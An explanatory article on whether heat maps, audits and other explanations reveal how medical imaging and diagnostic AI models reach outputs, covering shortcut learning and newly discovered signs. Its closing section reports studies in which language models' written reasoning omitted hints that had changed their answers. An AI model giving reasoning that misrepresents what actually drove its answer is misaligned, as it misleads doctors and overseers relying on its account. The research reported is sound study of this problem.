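A developer or hospital can compare a model's explanations with experts' reasoning on a batch of cases before anyone uses the model. *PulmoX-Net* describes a chest X-ray model for which clinicians reviewed 100 heat maps. They found that 95% of the maps at least partly matched the region where they expected the abnormality, and they rated the maps' plausibility 4.39 out of 5 on average. But the model had classified all 100 images correctly, so the review could not show whether the maps look any worse when the model is wrong, which is what a doctor would most like to know.

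Even a perfect result on a random sample leaves room for failures. Suppose a dermatologist checks 50 random cases and every explanation matches. If the true rate of mismatches is *r*, the chance of seeing none in 50 cases is

(1 − *r*)^50.

If a model's explanations failed to match a dermatologist's reasoning in 6% of cases, the chance of seeing 50 matches in a row would be about 4.5%. By the usual 95% standard, 50 matches therefore rule out a mismatch rate much above 6% but not a lower one. A 6% rate would affect 60 patients in a clinic of 1,000. In general, *n* cases without a mismatch allow a mismatch rate of up to about 3/*n*, so the dermatologist would need about 300 matches to bring the limit down to 1%.

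Published checks can be much smaller. *TrustNet* presents a model that detects strokes on CT scans and shows its heat maps for six randomly chosen images. Where the model had correctly found a stroke, the maps marked the visible damage, and the article concludes that the damage drove the model's decision. Even if all six maps had marked the right place, this result would still be compatible with mismatches in 39% of cases.

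A larger sample reduces only sampling error. The 6% is an upper limit on how often explanations visibly fail to match the expert's reasoning, and a map that highlights a mole's border counts as a match even if it misrepresents what the model used. If an explainer produces matches equally often for sound and unsound models, 5,000 matches provide no more evidence about the model's reasons than one does.

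### Which explanations do doctors trust?

In *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023) tested what people do when they can see both how well an explanation matches medical knowledge and how faithful it is. They recruited 22 doctors by emailing staff at two Boston hospitals, and 22 students through computer science courses. Participants imagined advising an organisation on whether to recommend or reject various models.

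Han and colleagues invented the models and explanations. They told participants that every model was 97% accurate. They drew the highlighted regions on relevant or irrelevant parts of each image and gave each explanation a faithfulness score that was either very low, such as 0.05, or very high, such as 0.95. This score is the share of slightly altered inputs for which a simple model, used as the explanation, gives the same or nearly the same output as the black box. Participants first read how to interpret the score.

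The medical task was to tell pneumonia in one lobe of a lung from a collapsed lung on a chest X-ray. Since doctors and students differ in more than medical knowledge, two butterfly tasks served as controls. In one, only the students learned to tell male monarch butterflies from females, which made them the experts. In the other, both groups learned to tell monarchs from viceroys, a similar species.

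Each task had four images, one for each combination of faithfulness and alignment. Participants classified the image themselves, saw the explanation, and then rated the model from −2 (reject) to 2 (recommend). The table shows how much the average rating rose when the explanation was aligned rather than unaligned, and when the faithfulness score was high rather than low. Han and colleagues count the figures in bold as statistically significant.

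| Group and task | Effect of alignment, score high | Effect of alignment, score low | Effect of a high score, map aligned | Effect of a high score, map unaligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors, X-rays | **1.81** | **1.11** | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| Students, X-rays | 0.23 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.09 |
| Students, taught butterfly sexes | **1.5** | **1.05** | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Doctors, not taught butterfly sexes | −0.1 | 0.25 | 0.45 | **0.8** |

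The doctors trusted the X-ray models more when alignment was higher. This was reasonable when the faithfulness score was high, because the heat map then described the model, but it was a mistake when the score was low. A map with a score of 0.05 gives almost no information about the model, yet doctors rated the model 1.11 points higher if that map marked the right part of the lung. One doctor wrote that the heat map was "more important than any F value stats", meaning the faithfulness score.

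Expertise seems to explain this better than profession does. The students behaved like the doctors once they had learned to tell male butterflies from females. When both groups learned to tell monarchs from viceroys, they both relied on alignment. On butterflies they had not learned about, the doctors gave little weight to alignment and more to faithfulness.

Han and colleagues also conclude that people without subject knowledge rely on faithfulness, but the evidence for that is weak. Only one of the four relevant comparisons was significant, and it came from the doctors judging butterflies. On the X-rays, neither property significantly changed the students' trust.

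Han and colleagues also misstate their significance threshold. Because they ran 36 tests, they divided the usual threshold of 0.05 by 36, which gives about 0.0014, but they print 0.0001. The results they mark as significant fit the correct threshold, and several would miss the printed one. The doctors' 0.82-point response to a high score on an aligned map had a p-value of 0.0026, so it narrowly missed even the correct threshold. With so few participants, this result does not show that doctors ignored faithfulness. They may have given it some weight when the map looked right and almost none when it looked wrong.

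The sample was smaller still after exclusions. To confirm the experts' expertise, Han and colleagues kept only those who classified all four images correctly. They report keeping only non-experts who got all four wrong, which is puzzling because someone guessing between two answers would do that only one time in 16. The participants also judged imaginary models with extreme scores, and no patient was waiting for a diagnosis. Doctors who knew a real model's record might respond differently.

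Han and colleagues recommend teaching users about this bias and developing simple measures of faithfulness for them. But the doctors in the study already had a simple measure, with instructions, and still gave models credit for unfaithful maps that marked the right place. Developers might do better to test the maps themselves and show doctors only the ones that pass.

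## Can experts catch a model that is right for the wrong reasons?

Experts can study a model across many cases before anyone uses it on patients, rather than rely on a glance at one heat map, which cannot show that the model has sound reasons for its output. Several teams have found serious faults this way. Other researchers have measured how often such methods miss a fault or report one that isn't there.

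### What ink does to a melanoma model

The ink shortcut is a real problem. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler and colleagues (2019) tested a neural network approved as a medical device in Europe. They photographed 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas through a dermatoscope, marked the skin with a violet surgical pen, and photographed the lesions again. Then they cropped the marked images to remove the ink.

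| Images | Melanomas detected, of 23 | False alarms, of 107 harmless moles | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 22 | 17 | 84.1% |
| With ink | 23 | 58 | 45.8% |
| With the ink cropped out | 23 | 3 | 97.2% |

The ink added 41 false alarms, but the AUC fell only from 0.969 to 0.922. The AUC depends on how the model ranks melanomas against harmless moles, and that ranking changes little if ink raises the scores of both. A hospital that looked only at the AUC might have missed the problem.

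Heat maps linked the ink to the false alarms, but Winkler and colleagues had already chosen to test ink. They suspect that many of the melanomas in the training images had ink marks beside them. Cropping the images cut false alarms to well below the number for uncropped images without ink, so something else in the wider view may also have caused false alarms.

### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, a large research project trained several kinds of model to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. A less accurate method produced rules that people could read, and one of them was that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

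Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls that nobody needed medical training to question this rule, but the team asked doctors to explain it. The doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor, so hospitals probably admitted these patients at once, sometimes to intensive care. The patients may also have noticed breathing trouble sooner. As a result, they died less often than other patients. The rule was true of the data, but a hospital that sent people with asthma home because of it would have withdrawn the care that helped lower their death rate.

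The team inferred that the neural networks had learned the same pattern from the same data. They could have corrected this one fault, perhaps by retraining the networks without asthma patients, but they decided not to use the networks because they couldn't tell what else was wrong. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia had also received unusually intensive care, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk.

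Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, later used data on 14,199 of these patients to train a model that was both readable and accurate. It has the form

log-odds of death = *b* + Σ *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) + Σ *f*ⱼₖ(*x*ⱼ, *x*ₖ),

where *b* is a constant, each *f*ⱼ is a curve that shows how one feature, such as age, raises or lowers the risk, and each *f*ⱼₖ does the same for a pair of features. The model uses 46 features and ten pairs, so a doctor can look at all 56 graphs. Its AUC was 0.857. A random forest, a black-box method that combines many decision trees, reached 0.846.

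The asthma pattern appeared again, along with two others that the original project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk, perhaps because those patients too received earlier and more intensive care. An expert can redraw or remove any of these graphs without changing the rest. Another graph showed that the records contained no heart rates between 40 and 120, apparently because staff had entered normal rates as zero.

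This case shows that a readable model can help people find faults, but not how many of a model's faults experts would find, because nobody had a complete list of them. Larger models are also harder to inspect. Caruana and colleagues presented a second model, which used 3,956 features to predict hospital readmission, by showing only the six terms that added most to the risk for each of three patients.

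Whether a pattern counts as a fault also depends on the model's purpose. Caruana notes that an insurer forecasting deaths would want to include the asthma pattern. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) identifies four reasons researchers call a correlation spurious: it is irrelevant to the task, it fails on new data, a human would not use it, or it causes harm. The asthma pattern might hold at any hospital that treats asthma patients aggressively, and the main objection is that acting on it could kill people. A doctor who compares a model's reasons with their own directly tests only whether a human would use those reasons.

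### COVID-19 on chest X-rays

Early in the pandemic, several teams reported models that accurately detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained similar models to find out what such models relied on. Their first dataset, like those of the earlier teams, combined images from separate sources. It had 112,120 X-rays without COVID-19 from one American hospital and 408 X-rays with COVID-19 from scientific publications and websites, so any consistent difference between the two sources, medical or not, predicted the diagnosis.

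The models had an AUC of about 0.99 on new X-rays from the sources they had trained on, but only 0.70 to 0.76 on X-rays from elsewhere. Guessing gives 0.5, so they lost about half of their advantage over chance. Models trained on a second dataset, whose images all came from one region of Spain, did no better on X-rays from elsewhere.

Heat maps often highlighted the edges of the image and the text markers that label the left or right side of the body. DeGrave and colleagues then tested the markers' effect by editing images. On one X-ray from a patient with COVID-19, they replaced the marker with one from an X-ray without the disease. The model's odds of COVID-19 fell from about 22,000:1 to about 80:1, and swapping random patches of the same size almost never had such a large effect. Even so, the model would still have reported COVID-19 with the new marker.

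Testing at a new hospital showed that something was wrong, but not how much of the remaining performance came from signs of the disease. The models also relied on how patients were positioned, which differed between COVID-19 and other images in both datasets. A network could also recognise a patient's sex in both datasets, which would help it wherever COVID-19 was more common in one sex. DeGrave and colleagues warn that external validation alone may not reveal shortcuts. They conclude that only a minority of the models' performance came from signs of the disease, although they did not measure how much of the performance at new hospitals came from shortcuts.

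A text marker is easy to recognise as a shortcut because it occupies one spot and is obviously not part of a lung. Sharpness and contrast are properties of the whole image, so a heat map cannot point to them. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes a way to look for such shortcuts in a dataset. Researchers build a detector for one suspected shortcut, such as contrast, and check whether it can separate the X-rays with COVID-19 from those without. The method revealed sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a public collection that computer scientists had assembled, but not in three collections that medical professionals had curated. It works only for shortcuts that someone has thought of.

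### How two dermatologists audited five classifiers

Heat maps are also poorly suited to skin images. The computer scientist Su-In Lee explains in the Allen School's *More than skin deep* that the medically relevant signs can overlap and show up as differences in texture and tone. Lee and other researchers therefore used pairs of altered images to find out what skin-lesion classifiers respond to. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, describe the procedure:

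1. The researchers obtained five classifiers, including two smartphone apps and an early version of a model that later gained approval in Europe.
2. For each classifier, they trained generators, programs that redraw an image of a lesion to change the classifier's output. The training rewarded images that looked realistic, produced the requested output, and could be turned back into the original. From each image, a generator made one version that the classifier called benign and one that it called malignant.
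3. They discarded pairs that failed to produce both answers and images with visible flaws. They kept 192 lesions, 100 seen through a dermatoscope and 92 in ordinary photographs, and used the same lesions for every classifier.
4. Two dermatologists examined the pairs independently and in random order. They did not know which classifier a pair came from or which version it had called malignant. They chose the version that looked more like melanoma and listed every difference they noticed, at first in their own words and later with the help of a menu based on those words.
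5. The researchers counted how often the dermatologists reported each difference, and whether it appeared more in the benign or the malignant versions.

If the malignant versions usually have darker moles, for example, the classifier treats dark pigment as a sign of melanoma. Twenty pairs took about half an hour to assess, so a dermatologist would need about 24 hours to assess all 960 pairs from the 192 lesions and five classifiers.

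All five classifiers relied on signs that dermatologists use. Darker pigment in the lesion was the most common difference for every classifier, and the number of colours also mattered. But the classifiers also responded to the surrounding skin. Two were more likely to classify a lesion as benign when the skin had prominent grooves, and one of them misclassified a harmless lesion as melanoma partly because the skin around it lacked such grooves. Hair and brown spots on nearby skin also affected some outputs. Some of these features may be medically informative, since brown spots can reflect past sun exposure, but they do not appear in established guidelines for diagnosing melanoma.

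The pinkness of the whole image, which probably reflected lighting or camera settings, also affected the classifiers' outputs. DeGrave and colleagues checked this by changing the colours of 20,260 real images and running the classifiers again. Pinker images produced more benign outputs from one classifier and more malignant outputs from another, as the dermatologists' descriptions had suggested. The researchers couldn't test most other features this way because they couldn't reliably change one, such as the pattern of pigment, without changing others.

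The audit also gives a reason not to judge a model by how much it agrees with doctors. The smartphone app Scanoma agreed most with the dermatologists about which version looked more malignant, but some of the other classifiers were more accurate.

Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, object that methods like this use one black box, the image generator, to explain another, the classifier. A difference between two versions of an image may therefore come from the generator rather than the classifier. DeGrave and colleagues partly addressed this problem by retraining some generators, which produced the same kinds of differences, and by changing the colours directly. Kelly and colleagues avoid generators altogether. They find the pixels that led the classifier to call a similar image diseased, then gradually shift part of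 the new image towards those pixel values until the classifier's output changes. These edits don't have to look medically realistic, so a dermatologist might find it harder to say what they represent.

### When nobody suspects the shortcut

Researchers can test whether explanations reveal an unsuspected shortcut by planting one in a model's training data and seeing who notices. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) did this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background to all the training images in one category, such as hand X-rays of children before puberty. They counted a model as faulty if adding the planted feature to other images made it assign more than 85% of them to that category, and as sound only if the figure was below 10%.

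Heat maps usually highlighted the tag when an image contained it and the model relied on it, but they couldn't do so for images without the tag. Maps from a faulty model still differed from a sound model's maps, and for three of the four methods tested, the two were only weakly similar. But someone checking a single model has no sound version for comparison. By contrast, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanation methods may be able to reveal unknown shortcuts. None of the heat map methods that Adebayo and colleagues tested reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers knew it was there.

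The maps also gave false alarms. When researchers added the tag to images, the maps often highlighted it even for sound models that did not use it. *Deep neural network or dermatologist?* (2019) proposes ignoring a melanoma model's prediction when the map clearly highlights an irrelevant area. A doctor who followed this advice would discard some sound predictions.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a model that identified dog breeds. The researchers warned some of them about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median rating of the faulty model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

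| Explanation shown | Without a warning | With a warning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 3 | 2 |

Concept scores estimate how much named features, such as stripes, affect the output. Only people who had both these scores and a warning rejected the faulty model. The explanations may have raised some doubt even without a warning, because unwarned people who saw heat maps or concept scores rated a sound model 4 and the faulty one 3. The participants were not doctors judging medical images, and a radiologist might notice a misplaced hospital tag more quickly. But a radiologist would have the same difficulty with a shortcut that did not appear in the images they checked.

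### Testing the audit itself

An audit can also report the wrong reasons. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) tests an audit on models for which the correct answers were known in advance. The audit uses an image generator with seven controls, one for each sign on a checklist that dermatologists use for melanoma. It raises one control, such as the one for blood vessels, keeps the other six fixed, and measures how much a classifier's output changes.

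To test the audit, they built control classifiers, each trained to detect one of these signs instead of melanoma. For the blood vessel classifier, a good audit should show that blood vessels affect the output most. They also trained a classifier on shuffled melanoma labels. Since it had no real signs of melanoma to learn, the signs should affect its output only weakly.

Before running the audit, Rahman and colleagues set criteria for judging it. For each control classifier, the correct sign had to produce the largest increase in at least three of four sets of generated images, and the increase had to be statistically significant. The strongest response from the shuffled-label classifier had to be less than a quarter of the typical response from the melanoma classifiers. The audit failed because, although it identified the correct sign for the pigmentation classifier in all four sets, it never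 did so for the classifier meant to detect a blue-white veil, a hazy patch that can indicate melanoma.

The problem lay largely in the veil classifier's training. Rahman and colleagues had trained it to separate the quarter of images with the highest veil scores from the quarter with the lowest. But clear veils were rare, with only 41 of 33,126 images scoring at least 0.5 out of 1. The two groups barely differed in veil but differed far more in blood vessels, so the classifier had mostly learned signs other than the veil. According to the audit, blood vessels and pigmentation affected the classifier most, which may well have been correct. The generator also controlled the veil poorly, so this was not a clean test of the audit in any case.

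Rahman and colleagues then built better control classifiers for the four signs the generator could change most reliably. They paired images that differed greatly in one sign but were very similar in the other six and had the same melanoma diagnosis. They trained four classifiers for each sign, and the audit identified the correct sign for all 16.

The usual alternative, concept activation vectors, succeeded for 11 of the 16. This method finds a direction in a model's internal numbers that separates images with a sign from random images, then tests whether a small step in that direction raises the output. It had also failed to detect the fault in the veil classifier, because its example images of veil were based on the same misleading scores. These poor results may not apply to every version of the method, since Rahman and colleagues tested only certain implementations and layers.

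The result of 16 out of 16 is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the four classifiers for each sign shared the same training pairs, so the test covers four signs rather than 16 independent cases. Rahman and colleagues also designed the new test after the first one failed. When they repeated it with scores from a second model, the audit passed all 12 classifiers for three of the signs, but they had too few suitable images to test the fourth.

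They then audited 18 classifiers trained on shuffled labels. About 13% of the tests on these classifiers showed a statistically significant increase. Under the rule for identifying a classifier's main sign, four of the 18 would have counted as pigmentation detectors and one as a detector of pigment networks. Some images produce higher outputs than others, even in a model that has learned nothing about melanoma.

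The size of the response was more informative. After adjusting for how widely each classifier's outputs varied, turning up the pigmentation control raised the outputs of six real melanoma classifiers by 1.01 on average, compared with 0.23 for the shuffled-label classifiers. It also raised the output of every melanoma classifier that Rahman and colleagues retrained or trained on a different dataset. This supports the dermatologists' finding that such classifiers use the pigment in a lesion. But the control also changed other signs, particularly veil, and no dermatologist examined the generated images, so the audit did not isolate pigmentation.

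### What an audit adds to a glance

Suppose 2% of the photographs at a clinic contain ink, and a melanoma model relies on that ink. A dermatologist who checks the explanation for one random patient has a 2% chance of seeing a case that could reveal the problem. A team that checks 200 random patients has a 98% chance of seeing at least one such case. The team can also draw ink marks, as Winkler and colleagues did, and count the extra false alarms.

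An audit can reveal patterns that are invisible in any single image. A dermatologist who sees one pinkish photograph has no reason to suspect that its colour affected the output, but the pattern becomes clear across hundreds of paired images. The team can then change the colour, measure the effect, and use shuffled-label classifiers to learn how large an effect must be to be meaningful. A doctor with one patient and one heat map usually has no such standard.

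The experts in an audit do not need to understand machine learning. The two dermatologists described differences between pictures in ordinary medical terms, while other members of the team built the generators and tested the effect of colour. But dermatologists can report only differences they can see and name, and DeGrave and colleagues acknowledge that their audit may have missed patterns specific to the models.

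## What if the model uses signs that doctors do not know?

Two of the skin-lesion classifiers that dermatologists audited treated grooves in the surrounding skin as a sign that a lesion was benign. The classifiers may have learned a coincidence in their training images or a real sign that dermatologists have never used. Being able to describe the grooves did not tell the dermatologists which it was.

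A doctor who trusts a model only when its reasons match their own will reject the grooves either way. They will also distrust the model wherever it has learned something new, which is where the doctor could learn the most from it. But a doctor who accepted every unfamiliar sign would also accept ink marks and text labels.

### Sex from a photograph of the eye

Eye doctors cannot normally tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, trained neural networks on photographs from 284,335 patients, and the networks could identify sex with an AUC of 0.97 in two groups of new patients. Performance depends on the patients, however, and Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of patient specific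 information in the wild on fundus photography*, reached an AUC of only 0.80 in a more varied clinical population.

Poplin and colleagues looked for the cue with heat maps, which mostly highlighted the optic disc, the pale spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye. But they made the maps with smaller networks trained separately for that purpose, so even an accurate map would show what those networks used, not what the original model used. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* points instead to the fovea, where vision is sharpest. Its model predicted sex correctly for 85.4% of healthy eyes from an outside clinic but only 69.4% of eyes with a diseased fovea. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, from 2026, still calls the features behind the prediction elusive.

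In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023) used explanations only as a source of hypotheses. They developed a network to predict sex from retinal photographs, using 4,746 images. They then studied its heat maps, along with photographs that software had altered to make the network's output more male or more female. The "male" versions had more prominent blood vessels and sharper optic discs. From these pictures, the researchers listed 14 specific differences to look for in real eyes.

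One of their tools was Guided Grad-CAM, which had failed the test with randomised weights. That fault matters less when the tool is used to suggest hypotheses, because the researchers then tested each one on new photographs. Nine of the 14 differences appeared in a set of 100 photographs, and five of those nine appeared again in another 400. The second round was necessary because 14 tests at the usual 5% threshold have about an even chance of at least one false positive when no real difference exists. The five confirmed differences were that men had a greater total length of vessels, more branches, more branching points, more vessel coverage in one quarter of the retina, and a darker area around the optic disc. A larger optic disc was among the four differences that failed the second round, although the heat maps had often highlighted the disc.

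Delavari and colleagues then taught the differences to 26 ophthalmologists in about 15 minutes. Before the lesson, when shown one man's retina and one woman's, the ophthalmologists picked out the man's 51.6% of the time, no better than chance. Afterwards they were right about 66% of the time, according to Vancouver Coastal Health Research Institute's *Novel AI model explains retinal sex difference* (2024). These percentages are roughly comparable to AUCs, which measure how often a model ranks random pairs correctly. The ophthalmologists came close to Delavari and colleagues' network, which scored 0.66 and 0.73 on two sets of photographs, but remained far below 0.97.

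The lesson included 50 practice pairs with answers, so the ophthalmologists may also have learned cues that nobody had described. The study showed that men's and women's eyes differ in five ways, but it did not show that the network relied on those differences.

### Race from an X-ray

Radiologists cannot tell a patient's race from a chest X-ray either. In *Reading Race*, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. The networks identified Black patients with an AUC of at least 0.96, even on X-rays from other hospitals. The researchers then tried to find the cue by removing information from the images.

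| What the model received | AUC |
|---|---|
| Body mass index only | 0.55 |
| List of diagnoses only | 0.52 to 0.61 |
| X-ray with the brightest areas, such as bone, dimmed | 0.94 to 0.96 |
| X-ray with any one of nine squares blacked out | 0.90 to 0.91 |
| One of the nine squares only | 0.60 to 0.88 |

The last two rows measure how well the model distinguished White patients from everyone else. Five radiologists also examined heat maps and found no region that consistently mattered. When the researchers filtered the images until radiologists could not tell they were X-rays, models trained on them still performed well. Differences between scanners are unlikely to fully explain the results, because in two of the collections staff imaged all patients in the same places and the same way.

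A model's ability to recognise race from X-rays is also a hazard. If doctors in the past missed a disease more often in Black patients, and the training labels include those misses, the model could learn to report the disease less often in Black patients. A radiologist could not tell from the X-ray that race had affected the output. A heat map might make matters worse. A single square of the image often contains enough information to predict race, so the map could correctly highlight the diseased part of the lung while the model was also using that part to recognise race.

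Banerjee and colleagues tested whether a network trained only to detect disease had this ability. They replaced its last layer with one trained to predict race, left the rest unchanged, and got an AUC of 0.86 for Black patients. The network therefore contained information about race, but the experiment does not show that its diagnoses depended on that information. A hospital could investigate this by comparing how often the model misses disease in Black and White patients, which requires records of race but no explanation of any output. The researchers doubt that developers could remove the information, because suppressing it required degrading the images so badly that they would often be useless for diagnosis.

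### A sign that pathologists learned from a model

After surgeons remove a bowel tumour, a pathologist examines thin slices of it under a microscope. Chemotherapy helps only a small share of patients whose cancer has not reached the lymph nodes, so doctors want to know which tumours are most dangerous. In *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021) used slides from 3,652 cases in Austria to develop a model that predicts death from the cancer. They did not specify which features it should use. Its AUC for predicting five-year survival was 0.70 in one group of new patients and 0.69 in a later group.

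Nine facts that doctors already record, such as the tumour's depth and spread to lymph nodes, explained only 18% of the variation in the model's scores. A pathologist who compared the model with textbook reasons would therefore have been unable to explain most of that variation. The researchers then used a second program to sort small patches of the slides into 200 groups by appearance. The amount of each group in a patient's slides explained 73% to 80% of the variation.

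Three pathologists described the ten most informative groups. The model gave its highest average risk score, 2.76, to a group of patches showing small clumps of abnormal tumour cells next to fat, which the researchers named the tumour-adipose feature. The next highest group averaged 0.97. Another of the ten groups consisted of out-of-focus patches, mostly of less aggressive tumour, and the model associated it with lower risk. Blur itself does not improve survival. The model may have been responding to the tumour in those patches, but researchers using this method could just as easily find a shortcut, such as a reliance on blur, as a new sign of disease.

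The amount of the tumour-adipose feature, as measured by computer, predicted survival almost as well as the whole model did (AUC 0.66 versus 0.68). It still predicted survival among tumours in the same depth category, so it was not merely a measure of how deep the tumour had grown. Five people could also recognise the feature, judging whether it was present in each of 200 patches with 87% to 95.5% accuracy.

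L’Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification*, then tested whether pathologists could use the sign without the model. Two pathologists studied examples and scored slides from 258 patients at an Italian hospital without knowing what had happened to them. They agreed on 72% of patients when choosing among four levels, and on 90% when deciding only whether the feature was widespread. Since it was not widespread in most tumours, they would often have agreed by luck. A measure called kappa corrects for this:

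κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa was 0.69, so chance alone would have produced about 68% agreement. Kappa is lower for some signs that pathologists already use, such as cancer cells inside small vessels.

Within four years, 34 of the 63 patients with the widespread feature had died (54%), compared with 60 of the other 195 (31%). After adjustment for cancer stage, patients with the widespread feature died at 1.87 times the rate of patients without the feature (95% confidence interval 1.23 to 2.85). Smaller amounts made no clear difference. The evidence on deaths from the cancer itself was weaker because there were only 36 such deaths. One planned comparison grouped tumours that had several spots of the feature with those where it was widespread. In that group, the rate of death from the cancer was 1.86 times as high, but the confidence interval ran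 from 0.95 to 3.62.

Pathologists in Germany had meanwhile noticed a similar sign without using a model. They looked for tumour cells that touch fat directly. *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker* compares this sign with the model's and finds striking similarities. Reitsam, Märkl and colleagues (2026), in *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA) predicts adverse outcome*, combined seven groups totalling 5,932 patients and found that those with the pathologists' sign died of their cancer at 1.77 times the rate of the others.

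A single point of contact is enough for the German sign, while the tumour-adipose feature seemed to matter only when it was widespread. All the studies that Reitsam and colleagues combined looked back at old cases, and Reitsam had worked on several of them. Still, a quirk of the Austrian slides is unlikely to have led German pathologists to nearly the same sign. It remains unknown whether using the sign to choose who gets chemotherapy would help patients live longer.

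### A candidate sign of Alzheimer's disease

A more recent case is at a much earlier stage. Dying cells release fragments of DNA into the blood, and Pleiades, a model built by the company Prima Mente, can use them to detect Alzheimer's disease. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, investigated how it does this. *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes a method that breaks a model's internal numbers into separate features and estimates how much each contributes to the output. Nine features accounted for most of the model's performance, and all nine closely tracked the length of the DNA fragments. The researchers had expected chemical tags on the DNA to matter most, because earlier studies had linked those to the disease.

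They then built a simple equation using only fragment lengths. They fitted it to data from 81 people, about half of whom had Alzheimer's, and tested it on 25 people from a separate study. Its AUC was 0.78, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.56 to 0.95. The low end of that range is barely better than guessing. An equation based on the chemical tags scored 0.55, with an interval of 0.29 to 0.79. The two intervals overlap so much that fragment length may not be the better sign.

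The equation did not detect Parkinson's disease (AUC 0.51), which suggests that it does not simply respond to any brain disease. But Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length may reflect how researchers collected the data rather than the disease, and that only laboratory work could establish a mechanism. It calls the result an early proof of concept and reports that validation in larger groups is under way. For now, fragment length is reasonable to study, but doctors should not use it to diagnose anyone.

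### Tests that do not depend on agreement

Researchers could use four tests, each of which would catch a different mistake, to find out whether skin grooves are a real sign of a harmless lesion.

| Test | What it would catch | What could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Change only the grooves in an image and run the model again | An explanation that wrongly names the grooves | An ink mark that really does change the output |
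| Check whether grooves predict biopsy results in new patients | A coincidence, or a habit of one clinic | A habit that all the clinics share |
| Propose a biological mechanism and test what else it predicts | A pattern that comes from cameras or staff | A mistaken theory whose predictions happen to hold |
| Teach dermatologists to see the grooves and test them on new images | A description that does not capture the sign | An ink mark, which anyone can learn to see |

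Testing signs on new patients is especially good at removing coincidences. Suppose the explanations of various models suggest 100 unfamiliar signs, of which ten are real and 90 are coincidences. A test that passes 80% of real signs and 5% of coincidences would leave eight real signs and four or five coincidences. Repeating the test on different patients would leave about six real signs and probably no coincidences.

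Repetition is less useful against a pattern like the asthma rule, which could recur at many hospitals. Researchers had to ask why the pattern held to see the danger. They should not always have to supply a mechanism, since doctors used aspirin long before anyone knew how it worked. Mechanisms are also easy to think of. Wulczyn and colleagues suggest that the tumour-adipose feature might reflect obesity, bowel inflammation, harmful effects of fat cells near the tumour, or the shape of the tumour's edge. A proposed mechanism becomes useful evidence when it predicts something that researchers have not yet checked.

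A fair test of teaching needs a comparison group that practises on the same images and sees the right answers, but is not told about the grooves. If the dermatologists who learned about the grooves did better than this group on new patients, the description would have been useful. They could then look for grooves themselves and notice when a model misread them.

Researchers have not found a particular feature that models use to identify race on X-rays, so nobody can yet alter, describe or teach it. A radiologist cannot check whether the model used race in reading a given X-ray, so the hospital has to look for harm in the model's results across groups of patients.

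## Does a language model's written reasoning show how it reached a diagnosis?

A language model can give its reasons in ordinary medical language, so a doctor doesn't have to interpret a heat map or learn an unfamiliar sign. Many models write a chain of thought, which is step-by-step reasoning that comes before or alongside the answer.

It is much harder to tell whether the text describes how the model reached its answer. Language models learn from textbooks, case reports and exam solutions that give good reasons for their diagnoses, so they can write good reasons whether or not those reasons led to the answer.

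A doctor can read a model's written reasoning as an account of how the model reached its diagnosis or as an argument about the patient. If the diagnosis depended on something else, the account is false, but the argument can still be sound, and the doctor can check it against the patient's record and the medical literature.

### Planting a hint

To test written reasoning as a report, researchers usually plant a hint:

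1. They ask a multiple-choice question and record the model's answer.
2. They ask it again with a hint that points to a different option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option B.
3. They keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option. Nothing else in the question has changed, so the hint probably caused the switch.
4. They check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

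One way to test a model's written reasoning is to add a hint that option B is correct and see whether the model switches to B. If it does, and its reasoning gives only medical grounds for B, the reasoning has left out what changed the answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces this test to Turpin and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that suggested answers could sway models without appearing in their reasoning. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two models trained to reason at length. When hints influenced the models' answers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned them 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so a more detailed account is not necessarily more faithful.

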